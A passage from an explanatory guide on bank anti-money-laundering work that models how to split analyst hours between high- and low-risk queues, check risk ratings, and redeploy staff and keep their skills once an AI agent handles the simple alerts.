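Under a rule that favours higher-risk customers, a bank must still decide how much staff time to move to them. It can do this by comparing marginal yields, meaning the number of additional useful reports that staff would find with one more hour of work on each queue.

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month to split between a high-risk queue and a low-risk one. Analysts start with the most promising cases in each, so each extra hour yields slightly fewer useful reports than the one before. If h hours produce 3√h useful reports in the high-risk queue and √h in the low-risk queue, doubling the reports from either queue takes four times the hours.

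Whenever an extra hour would find more in one queue than in the other, moving an hour there raises the total. The team should keep moving hours until the marginal yields are equal. With x hours on high risk and y on low risk, that means

3 / (2√x) = 1 / (2√y)

which gives √x = 3√y, or x = 9y. Since x and y add up to 1,000, the best split is 900 and 100.

| High-risk hours | Low-risk hours | High-risk reports | Low-risk reports | Total |
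|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 67.1 | 22.4 | 89.4 |
| 800 | 200 | 84.9 | 14.1 | 99.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 950 | 50 | 92.5 | 7.1 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 94.9 | 0 | 94.9 |

At the best split of staff time between the high-risk and low-risk queues, finding one more report would take about 20 hours in either. If staff spent every hour on high-risk customers, they would find about five fewer reports, because they would find only five in the last 100 hours, compared with ten if they spent those hours on the low-risk queue.

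The number of reports found changes very little near the best split. The bank finds about 99 or more if it spends 800 to 950 hours on high-risk work, so it does not need exact estimates of the yields. It mainly needs to avoid splitting the hours evenly or spending none on the low-risk queue.

The same model can be used to value the time that AI frees. With another 500 hours, the best split is 1,350 and 150, and the total rises to about 122 reports. The team works 50% more hours and produces 22% more reports, so each extra report takes roughly 22 hours. A board can compare that figure with the cost of the analysts.

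### Measuring the yields

A real bank has no formula for its yields, so it has to estimate them. Average yields can mislead because they don't show what additional hours would produce. If 100 hours on police tips lead to ten reports, the average is excellent, but another 100 hours would find nothing if analysts have already worked through every tip.

Moving some hours to high-risk work and watching the total number of reports is also a poor test. If the team starts from an even split and moves 100 hours, it should gain about four reports a month. But the total varies by about nine a month through chance, so the gain would take years to confirm.

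Comparing the cases analysts reached last works better. At the even split, the last 100 hours of work yield about seven reports a month in the high-risk queue and two in the low-risk queue. After four months, the totals would be around 28 and 9, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This only requires analysts to work on the most promising cases first and record their hours.

The bank must also decide what counts as a useful report. A report that exposes a trafficking ring is worth more than one about a shopkeeper hiding a little income. If the average low-risk report is worth half as much as a high-risk one, the best split moves to about 973 hours on high-risk work and 27 on low-risk work. Analysts who know that the bank only counts reports can raise their yield by filing whenever they are in doubt.

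### Checking the risk ratings

All this depends on the ratings that assign customers to the two queues. If both queues were equally productive, each yielding √h reports from h hours of work, an even split of the 1,000 hours would produce about 45 reports. The 900–100 split would produce 40, and spending every hour on the high-risk queue would produce only 32. Keeping some hours in the low-risk queue therefore limits the loss from bad ratings, and it gives up little if the ratings are good.

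A bank's own results can make bad risk ratings look accurate. Suppose 1% of customers in both the high-risk and low-risk queues are launderers, and analysts spend 90% of their time on the high-risk queue. They review 1,800 high-risk customers and find 18 launderers, then review 200 low-risk customers and find two. The bank may conclude that 90% of its launderers are high-risk customers, but analysts found launderers at the same rate in both queues and reviewed nine times as many high-risk customers.

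Random checks of low-risk customers guard against this. With 50 hours a month, analysts can review 1,200 such customers a year. If the bank believes that one in a thousand is laundering money, it should expect to find about one, and finding six would be strong evidence that the rating is wrong. Even if it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25%. Checks on customers who had no alert can also count towards the bank's below-the-line testing.

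### What the higher-risk work involves

An analyst who reviews an alert usually looks at one customer. In a network investigation, the analyst follows payments and shared details, such as phone numbers, addresses and login devices, to everyone connected with that customer. Suppose twelve new courier firms each trigger an alert. Reviewing them separately takes six hours in total, and each review may find a plausible reason to close the alert. An investigator who spends 40 hours on the whole group might discover that one phone controls all twelve accounts and that all twelve firms pay the same company.

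Criminal networks also operate across banks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American firms to share information about suspected laundering with each other, and the authorities can combine reports from different firms. Morrison Foerster describes a FinCEN analysis of investment scams that drew on 33,904 reports covering about $12.7 billion. Reports are much easier to connect when investigators name the other accounts, devices and companies in them.

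Complex customers, such as a chain of companies that ends in a trust, take time because staff have to work out who really owns them. This work has become harder in the United States, where a rule that took effect in August 2026 permanently exempts American companies from reporting their true owners to FinCEN. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, notes that banks had hoped to use the database of these reports for their customer checks. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from American companies before it first lifted the requirement in March 2025, and it now plans to delete the information about US persons, according to Pycraft.

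FATF's assessors rated US transparency about company ownership as Low, the same as in 2016. They noted that roughly 11,667 foreign companies a year still have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the law was originally meant to cover, and that state registries generally do not collect the information either. The other Low rating was for supervision outside the financial sector, where lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies have no comprehensive AML duties. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) describes both gaps as vulnerabilities in an otherwise capable system. A bank may therefore receive money for a property purchase before anyone else has checked the company behind it. An AI system can summarise the documents a customer supplies, but it cannot look up an owner who is not in any register.

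Asking the customer is sometimes the quickest way to resolve a complex case. American regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists. An analyst with half an hour per alert seldom has time to call the customer and check the answer.

Experienced staff can also work with the police. Under section 314(a) of the same act, investigators can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or have handled transactions for a suspect. FinCEN also runs a voluntary partnership, FinCEN Exchange, in which banks and agencies share information on particular threats. An analyst who spends a week tracing payments for a live investigation may file no reports, so a bank that judges analysts by the number of reports they file will discourage this work.

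Some of the freed time should go to testing the AI, because an experienced investigator may uncover more laundering by finding one fault in it than by working any single case.

Not every alert reviewer can move straight into these jobs. Someone who has spent three years closing simple alerts may need months of training before leading a network investigation, and some reviewers will not want to move. The bank should budget for that training as part of the change and start it before deploying the agent.

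### How analysts learn when AI takes the easy alerts

New analysts have usually learned the job on simple alerts. After a few hundred, they know what a restaurant's takings look like, how families send money home and when a builder buys materials. They need this knowledge of ordinary behaviour to recognise what is odd in a difficult case. If an agent closes the simple alerts, recruits start with the hard ones, and in five years the bank may have nobody able to check the agent's work.

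Experienced staff may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and reading bank records is a different skill.

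A bank can still train recruits on ordinary alerts while keeping most of the time the agent saves. The hypothetical bank could have each recruit review 500 of these alerts in their first six months, without seeing the agent's decisions. At half an hour per alert, ten recruits a year would need 2,500 hours, about 7% of the time the agent frees. A senior analyst should discuss with each recruit the cases where the recruit and the agent disagreed, because recruits learn most from these.

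These reviews can also reveal the agent's mistakes, but the bank should not use the results to estimate the agent's error rate, because recruits miss more mistakes than experienced checkers do and the share they catch changes as they learn.

Senior analysts need practice as well. The bank could switch the agent off for one day a quarter and have everyone read alerts as they arrive. That would also show whether the department could cope if the agent failed.

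### Measuring whether the move worked

The bank should record its starting figures before the agent goes live, because it cannot reconstruct them later. After a year, the invented bank might compare these monthly averages.

| Measure | Before the agent | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours on higher-risk work | 0 | 2,100 |
| Reports filed | 400 | 424 |
| Reports that the authorities followed up | 20 | 34 |
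| Typical time from first suspicious payment to report | 70 days | 52 days |
| Share of random low-risk customers worth reporting | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Planted cases that analysts catch without AI | 60% | 58% |

The agent freed 3,060 hours a month, but only 2,100 went to higher-risk work. The other 960 hours equal the work of about six analysts, and the compliance officer should be able to say whether those analysts left, moved to another department or went back to reading alerts. A bank that reports only job titles could rename its alert reviewers "complex case investigators" and claim to have redeployed them all.

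The number of reports filed rose by only 6%, while the number that the authorities followed up rose by 70%. The follow-up figure, where the bank can get it, is better evidence that the work became more useful. The bank can check the last two rows for signs that it has neglected its low-risk customers or that its analysts have lost skill. Neither measure has changed enough here to cause concern.

Other changes during the year, such as a new police unit or a wave of easily recognised scams, could explain some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of redeployment, the bank could move a randomly chosen half of its analysts six months before the rest and compare what the two groups find.
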